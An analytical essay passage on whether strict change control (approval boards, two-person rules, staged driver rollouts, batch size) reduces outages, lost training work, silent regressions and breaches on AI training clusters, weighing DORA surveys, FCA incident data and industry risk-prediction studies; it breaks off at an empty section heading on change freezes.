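# Does strict change control make AI infrastructure safer or just slower?

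## What change control is and what it is meant to prevent

Change control is the set of rules and tools that govern whether, when and how people may alter a running system. A change may be as large as moving a bank's accounts to a new database or as small as editing one number in a settings file. *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, cites a definition of change that covers adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly.

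Organizations control changes because changes can break things. In 2019 financial firms reported nearly 1,000 serious incidents to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, and changes accounted for 17% of them. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the FCA analysed more than a million changes at a sample of firms. Only 1.6% of the changes led to an incident, but changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers and 24% of those that firms rated as highly severe.

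### Where formal approval came from

Much of formal change control comes from the IT Infrastructure Library (ITIL), a collection of good practice for running computer systems that the British government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency began compiling in the 1980s. Ivor Macfarlane, who joined the team in 1989, recalls in ManageEngine's *ITIL evolution* that the aim was to write down what successful organizations already did so that others could copy it. IBM donated its internal documents on managing change, and the first five books came out in 1989. Software makers then built ITIL's vocabulary into their products, which helped it spread abroad. Because the advice on change began as a record of respected habits, copying it does not show which parts prevent failures.

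A change advisory board (CAB) is a committee that reviews and approves proposed changes to production systems, which are the systems customers or staff rely on. CAB review and a senior manager's signature are both common forms of external approval, which is permission from people outside the team that made the change.

ITIL sorts changes into three classes. A standard change is routine, low-risk and follows a documented procedure. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide, says such changes are authorized in advance and need no new assessment each time. A normal change needs its own assessment, in proportion to the risk, and approval from someone with the authority to give it. According to BMC, a software company, the approver may be a supervisor for a minor change and a board for a major one. An emergency change must be made as soon as possible, for instance to end an outage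 or close a security hole, so a smaller group approves it quickly and documentation is a lower priority. Firms apply these classes very differently. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5% of the total in the FCA review, but some firms classified almost 20% of their changes as emergencies.

Law and auditing added another reason for formal approval. Segregation of duties is the principle that no individual should control a process from end to end. In software, this means that someone other than the author must approve a change, according to DORA, a research programme on how teams deliver software. Companies often trace the requirement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounts, or to SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle other firms' data. Many auditors take these rules to mean that a person who writes code must not be able to put it into production. The *2020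 State of DevOps Report*, a survey by the software companies Puppet and CircleCI, disputes that reading and argues that firms can often comply with automated deployment, review by someone other than the author, good logs and access controls.

US government security guidance gives committees a larger role. The federal control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3* requires an organization to review, approve, document and monitor changes, with a coordinating body to oversee the work. The guidance gives CABs as an example of such a body. For systems with the highest security needs, it also calls for automatically blocking any change that lacks the required approvals.

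### The systems at stake

A training cluster is a group of computers, sometimes thousands, connected by a fast network so they can work on one problem. Each computer, called a host or node, typically holds several GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Meta (2024) described dozens of such clusters in its data centers, where a small job might use one GPU for a couple of minutes and a large one might use thousands of hosts.

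A training run is one such job from start to finish. The computers feed a model large amounts of data and adjust it step by step to improve its outputs. This can take weeks or months for a large model. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, so that they can resume the run after a crash.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A large model may have trillions of them. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, so the weights are worth stealing.

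An inference service loads the finished weights onto GPUs, receives users' requests and returns the model's answers. A lab usually surrounds the service with safeguards, which are filters, monitors and access limits that prevent misuse or harm.

### One driver upgrade, from proposal to rollback

Meta gives the example of a CUDA upgrade to explain why it is hard to keep a cluster consistent. When researchers want a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, all the machines may need a new driver (the software an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware). Meanwhile, thousands of hosts are going through other maintenance.

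The team that runs the cluster first files a change request that lists the driver, the machines, the reason, the likely problems and the steps for undoing the change. This record is the control at this step, because it lets other teams spot conflicts beforehand and lets investigators look up what changed if something breaks later.

Next comes peer review, in which a colleague who knows the system examines the change before anyone merges or deploys it. The edit itself may be very short. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* explains that, with the company's management software, an operator edits one version number in a central policy, and a program called the upgrade controller applies it to every node. A useful reviewer therefore also has to consider the jobs now running and the CUDA versions they need.

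The team then tests the driver on a few spare machines. Automated checks run short training jobs and compare speed and results with those under the old driver. After testing, one company might require only the reviewer's consent to approve the change, while another might send the request to a change advisory board (CAB) that meets once a week and assigns a change window, a fixed period in which the work may happen.

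Rollout is the step with the most machinery. A staged rollout releases the change to a small share of machines first, the canary, and widens it as measurements stay normal. This limits the blast radius, meaning how much of the system a faulty change can damage before someone stops it. NVIDIA's controller takes each node through a fixed sequence:

1. It closes the node to new work.
2. It waits for any jobs that the operator has told it to wait for.
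3. It removes the remaining programs that use the GPUs.
4. It restarts the driver in the new version and validates it.
5. It reopens the node.

By default, the controller upgrades one node at a time and starts no new upgrades once 25% of the nodes are out of service. A node takes about four minutes in NVIDIA's sample log. At that pace, upgrading a cluster of 1,000 nodes would take nearly three days, even if no job had to finish first. The controller also doesn't wait for jobs by default unless the operator specifies which ones, and after 300 seconds it can forcibly delete any workload still using the GPUs. A committee that approves "driver upgrade, one node at a time" could easily miss that this setting may interrupt a month-long training run.

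Rollout takes much longer on a very large fleet. *PIMS* (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that maintains Meta's millions of servers. The targets are 45 days to install a new operating system everywhere and 90 days for new firmware, the software built into hardware.

Monitoring during the rollout should reveal trouble early. The controller reports how many nodes are finished, waiting or failed. But the upgrade also causes false alarms in NVIDIA's own health monitor, NVSentinel. NVIDIA's *Runbook* for these upgrades explains that the monitor loses contact with the driver, marks the node as unhealthy and closes it to work. If many nodes upgrade at once, the false alarms can trip a cut-off that stops the monitor from processing new events. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to disable the monitor's management of the affected nodes during the upgrade. The validation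 step and the engineers then have to catch problems on those nodes that the monitor would normally handle.

The last control is rollback, which returns a system to its state before the change. An operator can pause the whole upgrade with one switch and then enter the old version number, which sends the altered nodes through the sequence again. Meta's system automates part of this by halting maintenance when spare capacity runs out and withdrawing upgrades that fail. Rollback cannot recover the computing time that interrupted jobs have lost.

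Lead time and batch size describe the pace of change. Lead time is how long it takes a finished change to start running in production. Batch size is the number of changes released together. If the team saves up the driver, a firmware update and a network patch for one window, the batch size is three.

### Four meanings of "strict"

A manager who wants stricter control of that driver upgrade could be asking for any of four things. The first is more approvers, such as a director and the CAB in addition to the colleague who reviewed the change. This helps if one of them knows something the reviewer missed. The second is a longer wait, until the next meeting or the end of a freeze (a period in which nobody may change anything). Other users may report faults in the new driver in the meantime, but known faults in the old one remain.

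More testing means trying the driver for longer, on more kinds of hardware, and expanding more slowly from the canary to the full cluster. The evidence comes from running the driver rather than reading about it.

The remaining meaning is that individuals have less power to act alone. A CAB's approval may be only a database entry, and an engineer with the right password could change the version number without it. Two-person authorization prevents this with a technically enforced rule that nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a US government control, bars selected changes unless two qualified people approve and implement them, and it suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Such a rule is meant to stop a dishonest employee, or an intruder with one stolen password, as much as an honest mistake.

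A company can have any of these without the others, but research often measures them together. The Puppet and CircleCI survey defines "orthodox" approval by four practices: a committee decides, several levels of management must agree, changes happen only in fixed windows, and the person who requests a change cannot implement it. This definition combines who approves a change, waiting, and limits on what one person can do alone, while the survey treats testing separately. A result about orthodox approval therefore cannot by itself show which practice caused it.

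### Four harms behind the word "safer"

The word "safer" is just as vague. The most familiar harm is an outage, in which a system stops or becomes too slow to use. If the new driver crashes on an inference service's machines, users see errors and engineers know within minutes.

Lost training work is computing time that yields nothing usable, and the public may never hear of it. If a run on 8,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint once an hour, a crash just before the next save destroys almost 8,000 GPU-hours of work, and restarting uses more. A driver can also waste computing time without crashing if it slows some hosts, because many jobs need all their hosts to stay in step. For this reason, Meta calls hosts that are only a bit slower "extremely damaging".

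A silent regression is a change that makes outputs worse without raising an error. For example, new low-level software might do a calculation slightly differently, and the model's answers could get worse while every machine still passes its health checks.

Breaches of security or safeguards include stealing a model's weights and getting harmful requests past a filter. A careless or deliberate change to access rights can make a breach possible, and so can delaying a driver update meant to close a security hole.

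The change failure rate, the usual measure of change control, captures these harms very unevenly. It is the share of changes that cause an incident or have to be repaired or undone. Harvey's *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* defines it more narrowly as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, which probably means a rollback or a quick repair. An outage that follows a deployment clearly counts. Lost training work counts if someone has to step in at once, but a host that slows a run for a week may not. A silent regression is not counted as long as nobody notices it. A breach counts only if someone discovers it and reacts promptly, and a malicious change that does what its author intended looks like a successful deployment.

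The rate also ignores the size of a failure. A broken button and a ruined month of training each count as one. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that DORA's researchers came to see the rate as a proxy for how much rework a team must do, which is useful to know but doesn't directly measure harm. The FCA used a broader measure that included the severity and duration of incidents and whether they affected customers, but it still relied on incidents being recorded.

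### The question

DORA found no evidence that formal external review is associated with lower change failure rates. Yet high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous, complex technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, control change tightly. Chemical plants follow a procedure called management of change, in which staff assess the hazards of any alteration before making it. DORA and the high-reliability organizations may be concerned with different kinds of strictness and different harms. For AI training clusters and the services that run the models, the question is which controls reduce which of the four harms, and how much delay each control adds.

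## Approval by people outside the team

Most of the evidence against change boards comes from one series of surveys about DevOps, a movement to put the people who write software and the people who run it on one team. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* introduced the finding. Forsgren, Humble and Kim restated it more strongly in *Accelerate* (2018), and DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) tested it again. Forsgren and Humble worked on all three publications, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate research groups would be.

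### The surveys of 2014 and 2018

More than 9,200 people in 110 countries answered the 2014 survey. Teams that needed outsiders, such as a change board, to approve deployments had lower "IT performance", while teams that relied on peer review had higher performance. Puppet Labs based this score on how often teams deployed, their lead time and how fast they recovered from failures. External approval made no difference to recovery, so the lower score must have come from slower delivery. It also had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Humble's announcement of the results, Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014), said boards slowed teams down "while doing almost nothing to improve stability".

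The result on failures is less informative than it looks. The researchers planned to include the change failure rate in their performance score but dropped it because it didn't move with the other three measures. It also didn't correlate with any specific practice. Automated testing, for example, was associated with shorter lead times but not with fewer failed changes. If the survey couldn't detect a benefit from testing, it probably couldn't have detected one from a good board either.

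In *Accelerate*, which drew on four years of these surveys, Forsgren and colleagues reported that approval by an outside manager or board was associated with longer lead times, less frequent deployment and slower recovery, but had "no correlation with change fail rate". They concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all". That conclusion rests on slower delivery and recovery, since the share of failed changes was about the same. The 2014 survey, by contrast, had found no effect on recovery.

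*Accelerate* also compared different amounts of approval. *Chapter 7*, a reader's study notes on the book, lists four arrangements: outsiders approve every production change, outsiders approve only high-risk changes, peers review changes, or nobody approves them. Only the first was associated with worse delivery performance. Approval limited to high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. People who quote *Accelerate* against approval boards often leave this out, although it suggests that selective approval may not slow delivery much.

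### The 2019 survey

DORA's 2019 results rest on almost 1,000 responses. (The figure of 31,000 in the same publication is the total for six years.) Respondents rated how far they agreed with a series of statements, and DORA's *Survey Questions* lists six about approval. Three of them fit what DORA calls a heavyweight process:

- A senior manager must approve all significant changes.
- An external body, such as a board or a manager, must approve production changes.
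- The organization has a formal process for approving changes before release.

The other three fit a clear process. The respondent understands how to get a change approved, knows every step from "submitted" to "accepted", and is confident of getting changes through "in a timely manner".

These statements blur some important differences. A manager who sits beside the team and knows the system counts as an external body, just like a committee that meets every two weeks. DORA describes the clear process as lightweight, but none of the three statements measures this. A company with a demanding board and well-explained rules could score highly on both scales. The statement about timeliness also overlaps with lead time, one of the outcomes DORA wanted to explain.

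DORA sorted teams into four performance groups by deployment frequency, lead time, recovery time and change failure rate. The typical low performer took one to six months to get a finished change into production and said that 46 to 60% of its changes failed. Respondents with a heavyweight process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group, which typically deployed several times a day and recovered from failures within an hour.

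Respondents with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, but only 12% of all teams were low performers. If half of the respondents had heavyweight approval, about 17% of them would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the rest. The statistical evidence for a link between approval and performance was also weaker than for most of the links in DORA's model (p < 0.05, where most had p < 0.001).

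DORA then tested whether more formal approval was associated with a lower change failure rate and found "no evidence to support this hypothesis". But respondents reported their failure rate by choosing one of six bands. The lowest band was 0 to 15%, and the typical elite, high and medium performers all chose it. If an approval board had cut failures from 10% of changes to 2%, the respondent's answer would have been the same.

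DORA's summary goes further than this test and states that boards harm stability. DORA argues that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release larger batches less often, and larger batches are riskier. It reports that its data supported this hypothesis but doesn't say how large the effect was. This argument is about how waiting and batch size affect risk, which is a separate question from whether a board can spot a bad change.

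A sentence in the 2019 publication has caused confusion by saying that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Taken literally, this means that more approval went with fewer failures, but DORA's own test, reported in the publication's next paragraph, found no such link. DORA probably meant that approval made failure rates worse. Forsgren and colleagues used the phrase the same way in *Accelerate*, where they wrote that external approval was "negatively correlated with lead time". Literally, that would mean approval boards speed up delivery, but the same passage says they slow it down. The 2014 survey, which the 2019 sentence cites, supports neither reading because it found only a negligible effect.

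### The regulator's count

The FCA had better data on failures than any of these surveys, because it used firms' own records of changes and incidents. Its main sample was eight wholesale financial firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers. These 23 companies made nearly 68,000 major changes in 2019, and 3.8% of them led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes and 1.5% of the 33,000 emergency changes.

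Boards were one of the main controls on major changes, and they approved more than 90% of those they reviewed. At some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA said this raised questions about how well boards work as a check. It suggested that many act more like "flight control", which presumably means that they schedule changes and prevent conflicts between them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, however. Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes, six of which would cause an incident. A board with perfect foresight would reject those six and approve 94%, the same rate as a useless board that rejected six at random. The rate also doesn't reflect changes that engineers repaired or abandoned because they knew a board would question them. Incidents after approval are better evidence. Major changes usually needed a board's approval, so most of the 2,600 incidents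 they caused probably came from changes a board had approved.

Comparing kinds of change is no better as a test of boards. Major changes got the most scrutiny and failed more than twice as often as changes in general, but firms call a change major because they expect it to be risky. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of these changes and how hard they are to break into smaller pieces. These figures don't show whether the 3.8% failure rate would have been the same or higher without boards.

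Emergency changes seem a better test of approval, because firms shorten it for them. Their recorded failure rate was 1.5%, slightly below average, but the true rate could be higher. The FCA pointed out that engineers often make an emergency change while an incident is already open. If the change goes wrong, they may add the failure to the existing record instead of opening a new one.

Some of the FCA's findings support more governance. Firms whose arrangements for governing change had been in place for over a year had a smaller share of changes that led to incidents than firms with newer arrangements. Firms that drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to assess changes also had fewer incidents, and workshop participants wanted boards with carefully chosen members. This supports outside review when the reviewers have relevant knowledge. The result on long-standing governance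 is harder to interpret, because governance covers much more than boards and older arrangements aren't necessarily stricter. Firms may also overhaul their rules after a bad failure, so new arrangements could be a result of recent incidents rather than their cause.

The evidence on DevOps was mixed too. Firms that released smaller changes more often had higher success rates, as DORA would predict. But firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA said its sample was too small to draw a definite conclusion about this.

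Companies that sell alternatives to boards have been less careful. *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021), written for the software company Kosli, calls boards "risk theatre" and says the FCA's review found that traditional change management does not work. The article recommends DevOps but omits the higher failure rate among firms that used more of it. The FCA also listed stronger governance among the factors that can help changes succeed.

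### Evasion and rubber-stamping

An approval rule is only useful if people follow it. Puppet and CircleCI asked more than 2,400 people whether their companies approved changes "without proper consideration" and whether teams bypassed the process without consequences. They also sorted companies into four groups by their levels of formal approval and automation. Implementation success in the table combines change failure rate with deployment frequency.

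| Group | Formal approval | Automation | Implementation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering-driven | Low | High | Highest |
| Ad hoc | Low | Low | Good |
| Operationally mature | High | High | Low |
| Governance-focused | High | Low | Very low |

In the operationally mature group, approvers rubber-stamped many changes, and teams regularly went around the process. Puppet and CircleCI think old procedures had conflicted with pressure to compete with faster companies. An engineer who can deploy a tested change in minutes has reason to resent a committee that takes two weeks to approve it.

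Evasion can explain some of the poor survey results, but companies in the governance-focused group mostly accepted the approval process rather than evading it, and they still had very low implementation success. This weakens an argument that defenders of boards could make, that the surveys measure approval that exists only on paper.

Software can make approval requirements harder to evade. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a catalogue of designs for the automated pipelines that test and deploy code, describes a manual approval gate, which stops the pipeline until an authorized person lets the change continue. If the company also restricts who can remove the gate, nobody can deploy alone. The gate does not make the approver read the change, though, and according to the catalogue, time pressure can lead people to approve changes without proper review.

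The ad hoc group's result counts most against formal approval. These companies had little automation and little process, but they did better than companies with plenty of both. On an overall score for effective change management, 20% of the ad hoc group rated highly, compared with 32% of the engineering-driven group and 3% and 11% of the two groups with heavy approval.

Part of that gap comes from how Puppet and CircleCI built the score. A company earned points for efficiency if a change needed only one approval and the mandatory wait was under two weeks. A company that needed approval from a board and several managers therefore lost points by definition, even if its changes never failed. The same problem affects the finding that companies with highly orthodox approval were nine times as likely to be very inefficient. The ad hoc companies were also mostly small, and a small company usually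 has fewer systems for a change to break.

One result favoured the companies with heavy approval. Among companies that had gone furthest with DevOps, Puppet and CircleCI found that 75% of the operationally mature group could fully fix a critical security hole within a day, compared with 60% of the engineering-driven group and 53% of the governance-focused group. Formal approval evidently doesn't have to delay urgent repairs. But 37% of the operationally mature group's respondents worked in information security, compared with about 5% in the other groups, and they may have judged their own department's speed generously.

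In general, opinions about approval were a poor guide to results. The operationally mature group was the most confident that its process reduced risk and downtime, even though its implementation success was low. The engineering-driven group had the best results but a lower opinion of its process.

*The New Change Management*, an article by the market research firm Forrester, draws on separate research and reaches a more moderate conclusion. Companies that sent every change to a board had no better availability and no lower change failure rate than others. But companies with *effective* change management had better availability, and this was one of the strongest correlations in the research. This finding may be partly circular, because people whose systems rarely go down will tend to call their process effective. Forrester also warns against using *Accelerate* to argue that change management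 is useless, because the book compares central approval with local approval, not control with no control.

### Other explanations for the pattern

DORA says that organizations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. If troubled companies are more likely to set up boards, companies with boards could look worse than others even if every board helps. DORA warns that the extra approvals will make things worse, but it surveyed people at a single point in time, so its data can't show whether the board or the trouble came first. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same companies for several years, before and after they added or removed a board.

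Company size is another likely cause. DORA found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and attributed this to heavyweight processes and tightly coupled systems, where a change to one part affects others. Large companies tend to have both. The 2.6 figure covers companies of all sizes, so some of it may reflect systems that would be slow and risky to change under any approval rule. Puppet and CircleCI also found that as headcount grew, formal approval increased while implementation success and efficiency fell.

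The surveys all rely on people's accounts of their own workplaces, and the respondents were not a random sample. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that they probably came from organizations already familiar with DevOps. Many DevOps supporters dislike approval boards. An engineer annoyed by a slow board may remember its delays better than the mistakes it caught, and may never learn that it stopped a colleague's plan.

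None of the studies can show much about rare disasters. Suppose that one change in 100,000 does serious damage to a company and that a board would stop half of these. The average firm in the FCA review made 35,000 changes a year, so it would have such a disaster about once every three years without a board and once every six with one. Most managers would think a board worthwhile for that. Yet in a million changes the board would prevent only five incidents out of about 16,000 at the FCA's overall failure rate, too few for anyone to notice a difference in that rate.

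This gap matters because some changes do far more damage than others, as the FCA's figures for highly severe incidents suggest. Stopping one ruinous database migration in ten years might justify all of a board's meetings. The surveys here could not have detected such a rare benefit, so they don't show whether boards provide it.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

A fair test of a board would take many changes of similar risk, send a random half to the board, and track all of them, including any the board rejected. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done this. Several large technology companies have instead published work on the related question of whether a model can pick out the changes that deserve extra scrutiny.

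*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses records of past changes at Meta to predict which changes would cause severe incidents. It uses about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touches and how much experience its author has with them. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of the incidents, holding back 10% would have caught 27.9%, and holding back 50% would have caught 84.6%. With a language model trained on past changes, holding back the riskiest 10% would have caught about 42%.

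Someone who rejected 10% of changes at random would prevent about 10% of the incidents. If the FCA's boards rejected nearly 10% of major changes, the rejected changes had to be much more dangerous than the rest for the boards to be useful as filters. Firms could check this by comparing rejected and approved changes on a score like Meta's, but neither the FCA nor DORA reports such a comparison.

An incident that the model catches may still happen later. Meta applies the model when it wants fewer changes, such as at weekends or around Black Friday. An engineer whose change is too risky can revise it, ask managers for an exception, or wait until the restriction ends. If the engineer waits and releases the same faulty change on Monday, the hold only delays the incident, which still helps because more people are at work to deal with it. Abreu and colleagues measured how well the model chooses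 which changes to hold, but the benefit of holding them depends on what the engineers do next.

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. The company had been blocking all changes during live events, even though only about 5% had caused incidents. In a test on changes from 2024, the model flagged 79% of the risky ones, and 93% of its warnings were correct. Another large company, unnamed in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), has also moved from freezing all changes to judging them by risk. It says freezes lowered risk but made developers less productive.

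Meta has since removed human review from some changes that its systems rate as safe. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes handled by the automated process caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that engineers reversed them a third as often. The process accepts only changes that already look safe and excludes, for example, code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley rules, so these results do not show that human review is harmful or even unnecessary. This selection makes automation look good, whereas in the FCA's figures it makes review boards look bad because they handle the risky changes.

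### The claim that survives

In organizations that build ordinary software, requiring people outside the team to approve all or most changes is associated with slower delivery. Several surveys have looked for a matching reduction in failed changes and haven't found one. The evidence for the slowdown is stronger. It appears in every DORA survey that tested for it, and the reason is obvious, since changes have to wait for a meeting before they can run. The evidence on failures is weaker because it relies on coarse measures that could have missed a real benefit.

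The evidence doesn't establish two popular, stronger claims: that boards cause failures and that outsiders should never approve anything. The first depends on DORA's indirect argument about batch size and on correlations that could arise because troubled companies adopt boards. On the second, *Accelerate* found no significant link between selective approval of high-risk changes and slower delivery, and the FCA's better-performing firms drew on a wide range of expertise. None of these studies measured whether requiring a second person's consent stops a dishonest employee.

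For the driver upgrade on a training cluster, a director's signature therefore needs a specific justification. It is worth asking for if the director knows that a month-long run is about to finish. But if the director will approve whatever the engineers send, the signature adds delay and perhaps a false sense of safety. DORA makes a similar distinction in its current guidance. It recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and says boards should focus on coordinating teams and on decisions that trade speed against business risk. It also says boards are good at telling people about changes, but warns that members far removed from the work may not understand what a change will do.

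## How waiting and large batches affect risk

If DORA is right about batch size, an approval board could make a system less stable without ever approving a bad change, because teams may release the waiting changes together in a large, riskier batch. This doesn't apply to every approval process, since companies can approve changes quickly, release waiting changes separately, or make large releases less risky.

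### From waiting to larger batches

Suppose a team finishes ten changes a week. If it releases each one as soon as it is ready, the batch size is one. If it can release only once every five weeks, 50 changes go out together, and the average change waits two and a half weeks.

Waiting doesn't enlarge batches by itself. If every change waits exactly five days and the team then releases it alone, each release is later but no larger. Batches grow when many changes wait for the same meeting or change window and the team then releases them together. In *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe how Mozilla schedules Firefox releases. Each new version spends at least 18 weeks in test channels, but Mozilla staggers the versions so that one comes out every six weeks. A manager can therefore allow more time for faults to appear without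 making releases larger.

### The arithmetic of a large release

In the FCA review, 1.6% of changes led to an incident. If each change has that chance of a fault, independently of the others, the probability that a release of 50 contains at least one fault is

1 − (0.984)^50 ≈ 55%.

If each change has a 1.6% chance of being faulty, a team should expect 50 × 0.016 = 0.8 faulty changes in 50, whether it releases them together or singly. Releasing them together produces fewer bad releases, 0.55 on average instead of 0.8, because two faults sometimes share a release.

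Some of the gap between slow and fast teams in the surveys may come from counting failures per release. A team that counts this way would report a failure rate of 55% with batches of 50 changes and 1.6% with single changes, although its code is equally good in both cases. DORA's typical low performer reported a rate of 46 to 60%. A team with the FCA's average fault rate would fall in that range if it released about 40 to 55 changes at a time.

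So if batching makes things worse, it must do so by making each fault more harmful. One reason is that faults in a large batch take longer to diagnose. When a single change breaks something, engineers know where to look. With 50 changes, they can undo half, test again, and keep halving the group that contains the fault, which takes about six tests. That takes an hour if each test runs for ten minutes, but about six days if each test is a day-long training job.

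Two changes that each work well alone can also clash when combined. Fifty changes form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible pairs. If one pair in 10,000 clashes, the chance of at least one clash is about 12%. Releasing the changes one at a time leaves this risk in place, because all 50 still end up running together, but it makes a clash easier to trace. If trouble starts when the 30th change goes out, that change is probably one of the pair, and any of the previous 29 could be the other. After a batch release, any of the 1,225 pairs could be the cause, and testing half the batch at a time may mislead engineers because the fault disappears whenever the two changes are in different halves.

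Large batches also make rollback less precise. Undoing a bad release of 50 changes usually removes 48 or 49 good changes along with the one or two faulty ones. Averaged over all releases, including those without a fault, the team withdraws about 27 good changes per release. Some of these may be fixes that users already depend on, so engineers may hesitate to roll back while the outage continues.

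One clear advantage of large batches is that the team goes through the fixed overhead of a release only once. If a driver, a firmware update and a network patch each require a restart, installing them in one window takes every machine out of service once instead of three times. Very small batches suit a website, which can often take a new release with almost no interruption, but they work less well for a system where every release interrupts expensive work.

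### When an approval step pays for itself

An approval step is worth having when the losses it prevents exceed what it costs:

p × d × L > review cost + delay cost

Here p is the chance that a change contains a fault, d is the share of faults that the step catches, and L is the average loss from a fault. The two illustrative cases below use the FCA's fault rates for all changes and for major changes, and the other inputs are invented.

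| Illustration | p | d | L | Value of the step per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine change | 1.6% | 10% | $50,000 | $80 |
| Major change | 3.8% | 30% | $5 million | $57,000 |

Eighty dollars doesn't buy much review. If eight board members each cost $100 an hour and spend ten minutes on the change, the review costs $133, not counting any delay. For the major change, $57,000 would pay for several days of expert work and probably some delay too.

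A company that doesn't know d for its board can sometimes still decide whether review is worthwhile by calculating how large d would have to be to cover the cost. Suppose review and delay together cost $1,000. For the routine change, p × L is only $800, so review would lose money even if the board caught every fault. For the major change, p × L is $190,000, so catching just one fault in 100 would more than cover the cost.

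The calculation can go wrong if the share d includes faults that tests or colleagues would catch anyway. A director who spots a fault that an automated test already finds adds nothing. The FCA's rates suit this purpose fairly well because they count failures that got past the firms' existing checks.

The rule also assumes that the faults a step catches are of average cost. Suppose that 99 faults cost $10,000 each and the hundredth costs $4 million. The average is about $50,000, as in the routine case. A board that catches only the expensive fault has a d of 1% but prevents 80% of the losses, while a board that catches ten of the cheap ones has a d of 10% and prevents 2%. This is another reason to choose reviewers who know how a change could cause a disaster, even if they miss most small mistakes.

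The harm from delay is the hardest part to see. Users go without a change's benefits while it waits, and problems are harder to diagnose if waiting makes the next release larger. When the change fixes a fault, that fault also continues to do damage in the meantime.

### Evidence from companies that sped up

*Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known case for frequent releases. It studied Facebook and OANDA, a currency-trading company with about 80 developers. Both practised continuous deployment, in which developers release small updates soon after testing them. From 2008 to 2014, Facebook's development staff grew 20-fold and its code 50-fold, but critical failures hardly increased. The trend line implies that a month with 10,000 more deployments would have only four more critical failures, plus 13 more of medium priority and 61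 more of low priority.

These numbers show that a company can release very often with few serious failures. The study can't establish that small batches were the cause, because it had no comparison company and Facebook was improving its tools throughout. Facebook's batches also weren't always small. Developers could put an update into a daily or a weekly release, and Facebook reported that by 2016 the weekly release sometimes contained as many as 10,000 changes. The company then moved to nearly continuous release because coordinating such a large release by hand had become unsustainable.

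Facebook and OANDA each backed up their developers with a separate release engineering team that looked for conflicts between updates, judged how risky each update was, and sent faulty ones back. Savor and colleagues considered such a team valuable where reliability matters. Fast release also took substantial engineering effort, with about 5% of Facebook's engineers and 15% of OANDA's working on the tools for it.

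OANDA offers a closer comparison of large and small batches. Several banks ran customized versions of its trading software on their own machines and didn't allow continuous updates, so each release to a bank contained thousands of changes. Savor and colleagues recall that these releases needed much more testing and that the causes of failures were "significantly harder to isolate". By the time a fault appeared, the developers were working on software several generations newer. Bugs that annoyed the banks' customers but the banks considered non-critical went unfixed for many months.

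This supports the argument about diagnosis, since the underlying software was the same. But it is based on the recollections of people who favoured continuous deployment, and it includes no count of failures or repair times. The banks' customizations and separate infrastructure may also have made faults harder to trace.

OANDA also had a failure that lost it a significant amount of money within seconds. Senior managers first wanted more hierarchy, a more complicated approval process and a separate testing team. An investigation then found that automated tests had caught the bug before release, but people had ignored the warning because the tests raised so many false alarms. A longer wait before release would have helped only if someone had used the time to read the warnings. Engineers persuaded the managers to improve the tests and require people to consider the results before each deployment.

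The Firefox study is less favourable to fast releases. In 2011, Mozilla switched from releasing a major version about once a year to releasing one every six weeks. Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the switch and found no significant difference in bugs reported per day or in daily crashes. Developers fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them, because they left harder bugs for later versions. When the browser crashed, it had been running for a median of 360 seconds, down from 660 before the switch.

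The drop in running time may have had other causes. A Mozilla engineer told Khomh and colleagues that several big projects, including one to cut memory use, began around the same time as the faster schedule. Another engineer suspected problems combining code from about 30 parallel projects. The older group of versions also included minor updates that came out every four weeks on average, more often than the new "rapid" releases. This makes the study a poor test of small batches against large ones, but it is some evidence against the idea that faster release automatically improves quality. Less time between versions can also mean less time for testing and repair. This concern led Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues to examine more than 312,000 Firefox test runs in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*.

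The firms with smaller, more frequent releases may have had better results in the FCA's data partly for other reasons. Among firms that deployed at least once a week, 78% had mostly or fully automated their deployments and 89% used at least some microservices, a design that splits software into parts that teams can release separately. These firms also tended to have less old technology. A bank that doubled its release frequency without changing its systems might not get the same results. Some large firms also told the FCA that they couldn't easily split changes required by new regulations, which come with fixed deadlines.

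Together, these studies make it plausible that large batches are harder to repair, but none of them isolates the effect of batch size. All the data come from before AI agents wrote much of the code, so they are weak evidence about teams that produce changes far faster.

### Change freezes and the backlog

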